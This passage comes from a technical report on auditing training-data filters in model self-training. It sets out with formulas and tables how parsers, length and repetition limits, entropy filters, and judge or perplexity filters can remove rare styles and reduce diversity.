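Pass@8 and the number of strategies both rise, although the correct answers become much less varied. Real models can also be highly accurate but give very similar answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average.

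PCMD is undefined when a model gives no correct answers and unreliable when it gives only a few, so problems that the model rarely solves drop out of the comparison. An auditor should therefore use the same set of problems before and after filtering.

### What pass@k adds

Pass@k still shows how useful repeated sampling is. To estimate it, developers usually draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random subset of $k$ contains at least one of them:

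$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With two correct answers among 16, the estimate of pass@8 is 77%. The simpler formula $1-(1-p)^k$, which is biased downwards, gives 66% when $p$ is the observed success rate of 2/16.

The choice of $k$ affects what pass@k can detect. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as $k$ grows, the score approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. At $k$ = 1,024, a problem the model solves 1% of the time counts almost the same as one it always solves. A fall in pass@k at large $k$ therefore suggests that the model can now almost never solve some problems. But the score may not change if the model loses only one of two working strategies.

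### Acceptable responses and equal sample sizes

Most of these measures give high scores to nonsense. A string of random words shares few n-grams with any other text, and its embedding may be far from those of the other responses. A filter that removes incoherent responses can therefore appear to reduce diversity when it has only removed noise.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) show how large this effect can be. They gave 100 creative-writing prompts to models at different stages of training and had a language model judge the quality and diversity of the responses.

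| Score out of 100 | Llama-3.1-8B, before fine-tuning | Tulu-3-8B, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 32.2 | 90.7 |
| Difference between responses | 69.7 | 24.8 |
| Difference weighted by the quality of both responses | 9.9 | 19.0 |

On the unweighted measure, the original model looks almost three times as diverse. Once quality counts, the trained model scores about twice as high.

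The weighted score is useful for choosing a model, but not for auditing a filter, because it rises whenever quality does. Shypula and colleagues made a more suitable comparison using programs, sampling 32 for each of 108 prompts that specified the input but left the task open. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, and they counted two valid programs as the same if they returned identical outputs. Preference-tuned models, which developers train towards responses that people prefer, scored higher on diversity over all programs than models with ordinary fine-tuning alone. But among valid programs alone, they generally had more duplicates. They scored higher overall because they wrote more valid programs, which more than made up for the repetition.

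Invalid responses need to be excluded first because one of the paper's formulas scores a pair of programs as different if only one of them is valid. A set of 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken programs would score 52%, although it contains only one usable program. The valid programs alone would score zero.

Sample size causes a similar problem, since filtering always leaves fewer responses. Suppose a model uses five strategies equally often, and a filter deletes 90 of 100 responses at random.

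| | 100 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of strategies | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Number of strategies divided by number of responses | 5% | 45% |
| Chance that two random draws from the model differ | 80% | 80% |

The count suggests that the filter removed some variety, and the ratio suggests that it added a lot, even though random deletion favours no strategy. Shypula and colleagues found that the ratio fell as samples grew, and switched to a pairwise measure when comparing sets of valid programs of different sizes. To estimate the pairwise chance from $n$ responses, of which $n_c$ use strategy $c$, an auditor can use

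$$1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This formula leaves out comparisons of a response with itself, which would otherwise make small samples look less varied.

### Running the audit

The first step is to save every candidate response before any filter deletes it, along with its prompt, its self-training round, and each filter's score and pass/fail result. Many pipelines keep only the responses that pass every filter, so the auditor can't check afterwards what the filters removed.

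Next, people label a sample of the rejected responses for acceptability, style and, where it matters, strategy. They also need to label some of the responses that passed, because a pass rate is calculated from both groups. The labellers shouldn't know which responses passed. If a language model does the labelling, it should not be the model used as a judge filter, because it would tend to repeat the filter's mistakes. Having several people label the same responses shows which categories are clear enough to use.

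The auditor can then calculate pass rates by style. Suppose a filter stack keeps 8,000 of 10,000 candidates, and people label 200 survivors and 200 rejects. Each labelled survivor represents 40 responses, and each labelled reject represents 10.

| | Labelled survivors | Estimated survivors | Labelled rejects | Estimated rejects | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, common style | 180 | 7,200 | 50 | 500 | 94% |
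| Acceptable, rare style | 10 | 400 | 30 | 300 | 57% |
| Not acceptable | 10 | 400 | 120 | 1,200 | 25% |

Without these weights, the rare style's pass rate would appear to be 10 in 40, or 25%. The weighted estimate is that the style's share of acceptable responses falls from 8.3% before filtering to 5.3% after. This estimate is rough because it depends on only ten labelled survivors in the rare style. The 95% confidence interval for the total number of rare-style survivors is about 220 to 720, so the auditor should label more responses before changing the pipeline.

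The last step is to compare diversity at equal sample size. The auditor repeatedly draws random sets from all the acceptable candidates, each the same size as the set of acceptable survivors. If the survivors are less varied than nearly all of the random sets, the filters removed more variety than random deletion would have. Ideally, each random set contains as many responses to each prompt as survived the filters, so that a change in the mix of prompts doesn't look like a change in style. A second comparison without this restriction shows whether the filters also changed the mix of prompts.

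The random sets must not contain the same response twice. Standard bootstrapping puts each response back after drawing it, which creates duplicates and makes a set look less diverse than it is. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of websites that people built with AI, avoids this when estimating the uncertainty of its Vendi score by drawing 66 of its 73 sites without replacement, 1,000 times.

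### Finding out which filter caused the loss

When a pipeline credits each rejection only to the first filter a response fails, as in Yin and colleagues' counts, the loss credited to a filter depends on its position. Suppose a length limit would reject 30 of 100 acceptable responses in a rare style, and a repetition check would reject 25. If 20 responses fail both, the stack removes 35 in total.

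| Order | Credited to length limit | Credited to repetition check |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit first | 30 | 5 |
| Repetition check first | 10 | 25 |

Either filter can look like the main cause of the loss, depending on which runs first, even though the same responses survive in both orders. A developer who reads the first row might remove the length limit and expect to recover 30 responses, but only 10 would return because the repetition check would reject the other 20.

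The remedy is to run every filter on every candidate response, including those another filter has rejected. The auditor can then report how many responses each filter rejects by itself and how many more would pass if the developer removed that filter.

| Filter | Rejects by itself | Restored by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 30 | 10 |
| Repetition check | 25 | 5 |
| Both | 35 | 35 |

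For filters with a fixed standard, these two numbers are the largest and smallest losses that an auditor could attribute to the filter under any order. A large gap between them means that other filters reject many of the same responses. Here, 20 of the 35 lost responses return only if the developer removes or relaxes both filters. With larger stacks, the auditor should also test removing groups of overlapping filters.

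Running every filter on every response can take a lot of compute, especially when one of them is a large judge model, so pipelines often run the lightest checks first. The audit can instead run every filter on a random sample of candidates, with extra responses from rare styles if the auditor weights the results to correct for them. For each filter, the report should also include how many unacceptable responses would get through without it, since a filter that removes ten good responses may be worth keeping if it blocks a thousand bad ones.

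Whether a response passes a ranking filter depends on the other responses in the pool, so saved verdicts alone don't show how removing an earlier filter would change the training set. Suppose a layout check rejects the highest-scoring of four candidates, and the pipeline then keeps the best of the remaining three. Without the layout check, the pipeline would keep the rejected response instead of the one that replaced it. The auditor therefore has to repeat the ranking without the layout check and compare the two resulting training sets.

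## What format, length and repetition filters remove

Filters for format, length and repetition are usually short programs that check surface features of a response. Because the rules are easy to read, a developer can often predict before running an audit which acceptable responses the filters will reject.

### Format parsers

Filters usually require a boxed answer to match the reference answer, in order to remove wrong answers and ones that a program can't read. Because the comparison works on symbols, it can also reject a correct answer written in a different notation. Examples in *TinyV* (2025) include f(x)=2x where the reference had spaces around the equals sign, and an interval ending in ∞ where the reference had +∞. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of "180 minutes" for "3 hours".

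Rule-based checkers seldom accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on these programs, at least 99% of the mathematics answers they accept are correct. However, they accept only 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers and 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the reference answer in language, formatting or notation.

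*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a correct answer that was rejected for its format. The problem asked for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has it with probability 1/5. The model answered 0.028672, which equals 448/15625 exactly, but the checker expected the fraction. Across 500 answers, the checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. A model that calculates in decimals will tend to give a decimal answer, so a filter that rejects decimals could also remove that method of calculation. The paper did not test this, because it counts rejected answers rather than methods.

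A parser can accept 90% of correct answers, which is within the range for mathematics, and still remove most of those written in a particular notation. Suppose 10% of correct answers use a rarer notation, and the parser accepts 30% of those and 97% of the rest. The rarer notation then makes up only 3.3% of the accepted correct answers.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find these gaps without human labels. The auditor rewrites a reference answer without changing its meaning, then checks whether the parser still accepts it. Any rejection is a mistake. In the reverse test, the auditor changes the meaning and checks whether the parser wrongly accepts the new answer. One checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance grew with the size of the number. These tests show which notations a parser rejects, but the auditor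 still has to count how often the model uses each one.

Checker failures also cluster by prompt. *Checking the Checkers* reports a correlation of 0.53 between failures among eight responses to the same prompt, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means all eight fail or none does. Differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of this. But if a reference answer has an unusual form, the parser may reject every correct response, and the prompt then drops out of the training set.

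Losing a style can matter even when a filter keeps every strategy. Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, trained two small models on generated conversations to recognise what a user wants. Varying the users' writing style improved both models, while varying the topic slightly improved only one. The researchers suggest that when style is uniform, a model may learn accidental links between style and the correct label. They varied style during generation, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a format filter.

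### Length limits

A minimum length targets empty or unexplained answers, and a maximum targets padding, rambling and responses that never finish. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human and generated training data, discards generated responses whose lengths fall far outside those in a human-written dataset. This reduced the average length from 227 to 180 tokens, or word fragments, for helpful-assistant responses, and from 488 to 402 for summaries, so the filter removed mainly long responses. If the human writers were brief because writing takes effort, the filter may have removed some thorough answers for a reason unrelated to quality.

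The next examples are hypothetical. Suppose a pipeline requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, as *Minerva* does, and the task is again to add the first ten odd numbers. One model writes, "The first n odd numbers sum to n², so the answer is 10² = 100." The filter rejects this shortcut, although it is a complete solution, because it has only 62 characters. Another model uses a slower method, adding the numbers one by one from "1 + 3 = 4" to "81 + 19 = 100", and passes with 116 characters.

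A maximum can remove a strategy too. Here are two ways to prove that n³ − n is always a multiple of 6.

- **Factorisation:** "n³ − n is the product of n − 1, n and n + 1. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, so the product is a multiple of 6."
- **Cases:** The proof goes through the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6, with a sentence for each, such as "When n leaves remainder 4, n³ − n leaves the same remainder as 4³ − 4 = 60, which is a multiple of 6."

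If symbols and numbers count as words, the first proof has 40 words and the second has 144. A cap of 100 words would reject the second, although both are correct. Checking cases is also useful on problems where nobody has found a neat factorisation.

The effect of a length cap on a strategy's share depends on how many of its proofs exceed the cap. Suppose 20% of correct proofs work by cases. These average 350 words with a standard deviation of 100, while direct proofs average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and both lengths are normally distributed.

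| Cap | Direct proofs that pass | Case proofs that pass | Case proofs' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 400 words | Almost 100% | 69% | 14.7% |
| 300 words | 98% | 31% | 7.3% |
| 200 words | 50% | 7% | 3.2% |

Although a maximum length doesn't test for proof method, it changes the mix of methods because proofs by cases tend to be longer. The case proofs that pass are unusually short, so they probably come from problems with few cases. A model trained on the proofs that pass therefore gets fewer examples of proof by cases for the problems that need it most.

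### Repetition limits

Repetition rules are meant to catch text that gets stuck in a loop. They usually measure the share of n-grams or whole lines that are repeated, and discard a response if that share is too high. Verse, tables and code can fail such a rule because they repeat text deliberately. A villanelle, for example, is a 19-line poem with two refrains that each appear four times, so six of its lines (32%) repeat an earlier one. A rule that allows at most 30% would reject every villanelle that follows the form exactly. A table repeats its units and row labels, and a set of software tests may repeat the same command with different inputs.

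The case proof has the same problem.

| Proof | Words | Four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | 40 | 1 of 37 (3%) |
| Six cases | 144 | 59 of 141 (42%) |

A 20% repetition limit and the 100-word cap would each reject the case proof, so relaxing only one of them would not restore it.

Removing near-duplicates across the whole training set can increase variety. *Human or Synthetic?* uses a filter based on five-word sequences to remove responses that repeat themselves and responses that are over-represented in the collection. If the common style produces most of the near-copies, removing them raises the rare style's share. But if the rare style relies on a fixed template, such as a table with standard headings, its responses look like copies of one another, and the filter can lower its share. This filter, the length filter and other cleaning steps together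 removed about half of the candidates, but that total doesn't show which styles the removed responses had.

### An entropy filter over six rounds

A filter can also select for variety within each response. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tested one based on the entropy rate, which is the average amount of new information per word. The filter estimates it with a formula that needs only the text:

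$$\hat{H}_K = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, and $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest sequence starting at word $i$ that has not appeared earlier in the text. In "the cat sat the cat ran", the first three words are new, so each has a length of 1. At the second "the", both "the" and "the cat" have appeared before, but "the cat ran" has not, so the length is 3. The last two words have lengths of 2 and 1. The lengths sum to 9, which gives 1.7 bits per word, compared with 2.6 for six different words. Mitchell used the first 1,500 words of each document because the formula overestimates the entropy rate of short texts.

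The experiment started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each round, the latest model wrote 80 long documents, two on each of 40 topics, divided equally among encyclopedic, scientific, conversational and creative writing. A rule selected 40 of them, ten from each type of writing, and Mitchell fine-tuned the model on those. Mitchell added no human text. Each rule had its own chain of models, and all the chains started from the same 80 documents. The baseline selected documents at random. The table compares each rule's documents after six rounds with the baseline's.

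| Documents selected | Different three-word sequences | Vocabulary | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy rate | +42% | +30% | −19% |
| Least compressible with gzip | +17% | +17% | −7% |
| Highest average uncertainty of the model about the next word | +7% (not significant) | +4% (not significant) | −3% (not significant) |
| Lowest rate of repeated four-word sequences | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

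All four rules rank documents and keep half of them. Ranking filters can remove more of a rare style each round, but here the entropy ranking left the model's writing more varied than random selection did.

Filtering directly for low repetition did nothing. One likely reason is that the entropy formula penalises long copied passages much more heavily than the repetition-rate filter does. For example, suppose two 1,500-word documents each contain 97 repeated four-word sequences. In the first, one 100-word passage appears twice. In the second, 97 separate four-word phrases each appear twice. The repetition-rate filter scores these documents equally, but if all their other words are new, the entropy estimates are 2.4 bits per word for the first and 6.4 for the second. The first estimate is lower because nearly every word in the copied passage starts a long match. Doubling the length of the passage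 roughly quadruples its contribution to the entropy formula's denominator. The gzip program also detects copying, but the space it saves grows roughly in proportion to the passage's length.

This loop also tends to produce long copies. After six rounds without filtering, one document about the kindness of strangers alternated between two nearly identical paragraphs until it reached the length limit.

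How Mitchell prepared the training data may be another reason. Before training, Mitchell cut each selected document where four-word repetition began. This applied to every chain, so even the random baseline had some protection against repetition, and the repetition-rate filter had less left to remove.

The uncertainty filter failed because the standard deviation of its scores fell from 2.17 to 0.13 after one round of fine-tuning, which made the selection close to random.

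In the experiment, the entropy filter preserved some kinds of variety, but the benefit was limited. The 40 documents it selected from the original model averaged 3.98 bits per word, and by the end of the chain this had fallen to 1.43, compared with 0.79 for random selection. Its final documents also shared more wording with one another, with a Self-BLEU of 0.086 compared with 0.075 for the baseline. The filter scores each document separately, so it can choose 40 that are varied internally but similar to each other. Accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 73% to about 65% in the entropy chain, as it did in the random and uncertainty chains.

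A language model that rated the documents gave the entropy-filtered chain slightly higher scores for coherence and following instructions, so the extra variety was probably not just noise. The significance tests compare 80 documents from each chain, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if Mitchell repeated the whole chain, but a replication with a three-billion-parameter model found the same ordering, with 2.91 bits per word for entropy filtering and 2.12 for the baseline.

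The study also doesn't show that an entropy filter is safe for verse, tables or proofs by cases. These would get low scores because they are repetitive, so a filter that ranks them against ordinary prose would tend to discard them.

### Which text standard curation filters keep

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, ran human and generated YouTube comments through filters of the kind that developers use to prepare training data. They first packed comments into longer documents, then removed those that met any of these conditions:

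- More than half of the document's text overlapped with an earlier document.
- The document was among the least readable 1%.
- Its number of tokens per character was more than three standard deviations from the average.
- Its predictability to a small language model was more than two standard deviations from the average.
- It was nearly identical in meaning to an earlier document.

The first rule removed nothing. Retention over the full sequence of rules was highest for human comments and for comments from several models, each assigned one aspect of the video. Tripto and colleagues conclude that diversity improved retention, which is plausible because the last rule removes near-copies. But they combined the aspect-based comments into documents with a target length of 40 words and most of the others into documents with a target of 200, so document length may have affected the comparison.

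Tripto and colleagues also scored the documents with two classifiers, one for general quality and one for educational value. Generated comments from single models and from unguided groups of models were concentrated in the middle quality category, while human comments were more spread out. All the comments tended to score low on educational value. The researchers conclude that standard filters favour structured, knowledge-rich text over ordinary social conversation. They did not use the classifier scores to remove documents, but a pipeline that did could remove much of that conversation. The study filtered the comments once and did not test repeated self-training.

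Earlier filtering of web text favored similar features. C4, a large dataset used to train language models, includes only lines that end in punctuation and have at least three words, from pages with at least five sentences. Applying those rules to model responses would probably remove many table rows, lines of verse and lines of code.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of another C4 rule, which removed any page containing a word from a banned list, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The rule removed 42% of pages that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English. Only 31% of a sample of removed pages fell into mainly sexual topics, so many removals had little to do with the rule's purpose. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07%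 of the dataset. By the reweighting rule, its share would have been about 0.11% without the list, so the filter cut an already tiny share by more than a third.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) used articles from American high-school newspapers to test the quality filter that selected training data for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The filter favoured articles that were longer, used fewer first- and second-person pronouns, or came from newspapers in wealthier and more urban areas. This study and the one by Dodge and colleagues show that a filter can favour some groups of writers without any rule that mentions them. Both examined text written by people, so they don't measure what happens when a model trains on its own responses.

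### How much evidence comes from self-training

Strong evidence shows that format parsers reject correct answers, but most of it comes from scoring benchmarks and from reinforcement learning. The counts of these false rejections don't show how the share of a style or strategy changes over several rounds of self-training.

The evidence on length limits is weaker. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared individual methods of choosing training questions, including selection by length, with random selection. Selection by length worked well for mathematics and science when some of the models were used to measure length. However, the experiment selected questions rather than responses, measured accuracy rather than diversity, and did not involve self-training.

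Mitchell tested a repetition-rate rule on its own in a self-training loop and found no measurable effect on variety in long prose. Its effect on responses where repetition is useful, such as code or proofs by cases, is still an open question.

For many pipelines, researchers never test the filters separately. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, compared ways of generating varied requests for software tools, but did not run the pipeline without the filters that reject invalid examples. Song and colleagues check repetition and length in the same filter, so it is hard to tell what either check does alone.

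## What judge and likelihood filters remove

Rules about layout, length and repetition don't measure whether an explanation is clear or a story is good, so many pipelines add a judge filter, which keeps or discards responses based on a language model's assessment. A likelihood filter is simpler and uses only the probability that a model assigns to the text. If it keeps the most probable text, it directly removes unusual wording. Judge filters may do the same less directly, but the evidence is mixed.

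### From a judge's score to a filter

A developer can get a score from a judge in several ways. The judge can write a grade from 1 to 10, or read two responses and name the better one. The pipeline can also skip the written reply and read the probabilities of the judge's next word. Song and colleagues did this with code models, scoring each program by how much more probable the word "good" was than the word "bad":

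$$S = \log P(\text{good}) - \log P(\text{bad})$$

If "good" has a probability of 60% and "bad" has 20%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. Song and colleagues used a self-judging filter, in which the model in training scored its own programs.

A developer turns the score into a filter by setting a minimum or keeping a fixed share of the top scorers. A small bias in the score matters more as the filter gets stricter. Suppose unusual responses make up 10% of a pool and are as good as conventional ones, but the judge's scores average 6.8 out of 10 for unusual responses and 7 for conventional ones. Assume scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

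| Minimum score | Conventional responses that pass | Unusual responses that pass | Unusual share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84% | 79% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 16% | 12% | 7.5% |
| 9 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 6.4% |

The bias is 0.2 points in every row, but with a minimum score of 9 it reduces the unusual responses' share by more than a third.

### Keeping the most predictable quarter

Likelihood filters usually measure perplexity. For a response of $n$ words, the model's average surprise is

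$$\text{surprise} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

and perplexity is the exponential of this number. A perplexity of 5 means that the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice between five equally likely options.

Here are four descriptions of heavy rain, with invented probabilities for each word.

| Description | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
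|---|---|---|
| The rain was heavy | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.2 |
| It was raining hard | 0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Rain hammered the roof | 0.1, 0.05, 0.6, 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Gutters choked and spat | 0.01, 0.05, 0.3, 0.1 | 16 |

Given four acceptable sentences, a filter that keeps the most predictable quarter leaves only one, such as "The rain was heavy". The model already generates likely wording more often, and the filter increases its share further. Each unusual sentence is rare, but so many are possible that together they can make up a large part of a model's output.

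A filter's effect on the whole pool depends on its cutoff. Suppose 80% of acceptable responses have conventional wording, with an average surprise of 1.0, and 20% have unusual wording, with an average of 1.3. Suppose also that surprise is normally distributed in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Rule | Responses kept | Unusual share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most predictable quarter | 25% | 1.8% |
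| Remove the least predictable quarter | 75% | 8.8% |
| Remove responses more than two standard deviations from the average | 95% | 18.3% |

Song and colleagues kept the most predictable quarter. In this example, that rule keeps 31% of the conventional responses but only 2% of the unusual ones. Tripto and colleagues instead removed documents more than two standard deviations from the average. In this pool, their rule would discard the strangest text but keep most of the unusual wording.

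Perplexity can also penalise a response for being short. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, first scored stories without their prompts, and a one-word story, "Silence", got an average surprise of 6.2. The opening words of a text are hard to predict when the model doesn't know the topic, and a short text has few later words to bring the average down. To fix this, the researchers put the prompt before each story and averaged the surprise over the story's words only.

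In a small test by the same researchers, unpredictable text contained more faults. They compared eight pairs of stories by one model. In four pairs, they had sampled one story with more randomness, which made it the less predictable story in three of the pairs. The other four pairs were ordinary stories with unusually large differences in predictability. The two researchers rated coherence from 1 to 5 without knowing which story was which. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones, but the median scores were about the same, at 4 and 3.75. A perplexity filter would have removed some incoherent stories from this sample along with several good ones.

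Text with very low perplexity can also be low quality. Once a passage has appeared twice, a language model usually gives a third copy a high probability, so a filter that keeps the most predictable text can let repetitive loops through.

### Whether judges favour familiar text

A judge can favour predictable text without calculating perplexity. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka and Takahashi (2024) investigated why GPT-4 tended to favour its own answers. They found that language models rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it, and concluded that self-preference is mainly a preference for familiar text. If so, replacing a self-judging filter with a separate judge won't remove the bias when the same text has low perplexity under both models.

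A judge might also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a test for familiarity when judges seem to favour models from their own family. The researchers record the probability the judge assigns to each response, then check how much the family preference changes when they control for that probability. An auditor could do the same with a judge filter's scores.

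The bias may come partly from people. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) traces the narrowing of models partly to "typicality bias" in human preference data. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour responses that have higher probability under a base model (one without fine-tuning), even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that predicted these annotators perfectly would have the same bias, and more ratings of the same kind would not remove it. If four candidates are equally good, even a tiny bonus for familiar wording determines which one a best-of-four filter keeps.

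However, *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for biases in judges and found, among other biases, a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. Unusual information is different from unusual wording, so a judge could favour surprising claims in conventional prose.

### Length, formatting and confidence

The evidence is stronger for biases towards features that are easy to see. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on pairs of responses that people had compared. For each feature, a language model rewrote the pair, weakening the feature in the better response and adding it to the worse one. A second model checked that the better response was still better. The table gives the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite.

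| Feature added to the worse response | Least affected judge | Most affected judge |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11% | 74% |
| Attractive formatting | 12% | 62% |
| Confident wording | 6% | 68% |

General-purpose models did better than models fine-tuned as judges. High accuracy on ordinary pairs did not guarantee resistance to bias. Two of the reward models were each right about 83% of the time before the rewrites, but across all the biases tested, one changed 11% of its correct verdicts and the other 23%. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be less affected.

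Lai and colleagues found a similarly large effect of length. When they used a model to roughly double the length of the worse response in each pair, a Llama judge's error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5%, and a Mistral judge's rose from 34.7% to 65.7%. Cutting the padded responses back to about their original length lowered the rates to 24.6% and 29.9%. This suggests that the extra length misled the judges, although the cut responses may also have looked worse because they were unfinished.

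These experiments test whether a judge accepts a bad response with an attractive feature, but they don't directly measure how often it rejects a good response without one. Still, when a pipeline keeps only the response the judge rates highest for each prompt, choosing a padded response means discarding a concise one. Over many prompts, brief, plainly formatted or cautiously worded responses would become rarer. A maximum length doesn't correct this. If the judge favours long responses and another filter rejects anything over 400 words, responses just under 400 words are the most likely to be kept.

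### Whether training changes a judge's taste

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, tends to make the model's writing more uniform. If it also teaches models to reward uniform writing, a post-trained judge would reinforce the narrowing that post-training caused in the writer. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether it does in September 2026, using two open families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

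In both families, a base model goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and preference training on ranked pairs of answers. OLMo-2 has a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured each story's predictability with the base model of the other family, so no model scored its own stories.

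Post-training made the writing more predictable. Average surprise was 7.0% to 9.2% lower for stories from the post-trained OLMo-2 models than for those from their base model, and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr. Nearly all of the drop happened during supervised fine-tuning.

Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers asked which story was better and read the probability that the judge gave to each answer. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so that a preference for the first or second position would cancel out. They then fitted this equation, where $p$ is the probability of choosing story $x$ over story $y$:

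$$p = a + b\,(\text{surprise}_x - \text{surprise}_y) + c\,(\log \text{length}_x - \log \text{length}_y)$$

A negative $b$ means that the judge leans towards the more predictable story when the two are equally long.

| Training stage of the judge | $b$, OLMo-2 | $b$, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| Preference training | −0.064 | +0.076 |
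| Reinforcement learning | −0.069 | – |

The two stories in an average pair read by the OLMo-2 judges differed in surprise by 0.40, so the base judge's slope of −0.057 shifts its choice towards the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points. All the later training adds only about half a point. Zephyr's preference moved in the opposite direction. Because ten prompts leave a lot of uncertainty, the researchers also calculated a 95% upper bound on how much training could have increased the preference for predictable stories. It was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

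This doesn't contradict Wataoka and Takahashi, who studied the preferences of finished models rather than how training changes them. The OLMo-2 base judge leaned two points towards predictable stories before any post-training. Even a lean this small could matter in a filter if the judge is nearly undecided on most pairs and the pipeline always keeps the story with the higher probability.

The study has other limits. Every pair combined stories from two training stages, so the analysis can't fully separate a preference for predictability from a preference for writing from a particular stage. The models were small. No judge evaluated stories from its own model family, so the results don't cover self-judging filters.

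The wording of the question affected the judges' choices much more than predictability did. As a check, the researchers paired each of 60 stories with a copy whose words were in random order. When asked which story was better, every judge chose the intact one at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, all the trained models failed the check, and the fine-tuned Zephyr model chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. A developer who wants to protect unusual writing might well ask a judge for creativity, and with these models the filter could have let nonsense through. Running the scrambled-copy check first would reveal the problem.

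### Four code models over five rounds

Song and colleagues compared judge and likelihood filters with fixed rules in repeated self-training. They used four code models: SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion), StarCoder2 (3 billion) and Code Llama (7 billion). In each of five rounds, the current model generated programs from a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection for 3,000 steps. They trained a separate series of models for each filter.

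| Filter | Programs it keeps |
|---|---|
| None | All |
| Compilation | Those that Python can compile |
| Repetition and length | Those with at least 50 tokens and a repetition rate of at most 0.3 |
| Perplexity | The most predictable quarter of 20,000 |
| Self-scoring | The quarter of 20,000 with the highest "good" versus "bad" score |

The compilation filter and the repetition and length filter use thresholds, so the model kept generating programs until 5,000 had passed. The perplexity and self-scoring filters rank programs using the current model's probabilities, so their standards can change as the model changes.

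The main tests were HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems scored automatically by running the model's code. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at the start and after round five.

| Model and test | Start | No filter | Compilation | Repetition and length | Perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
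| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

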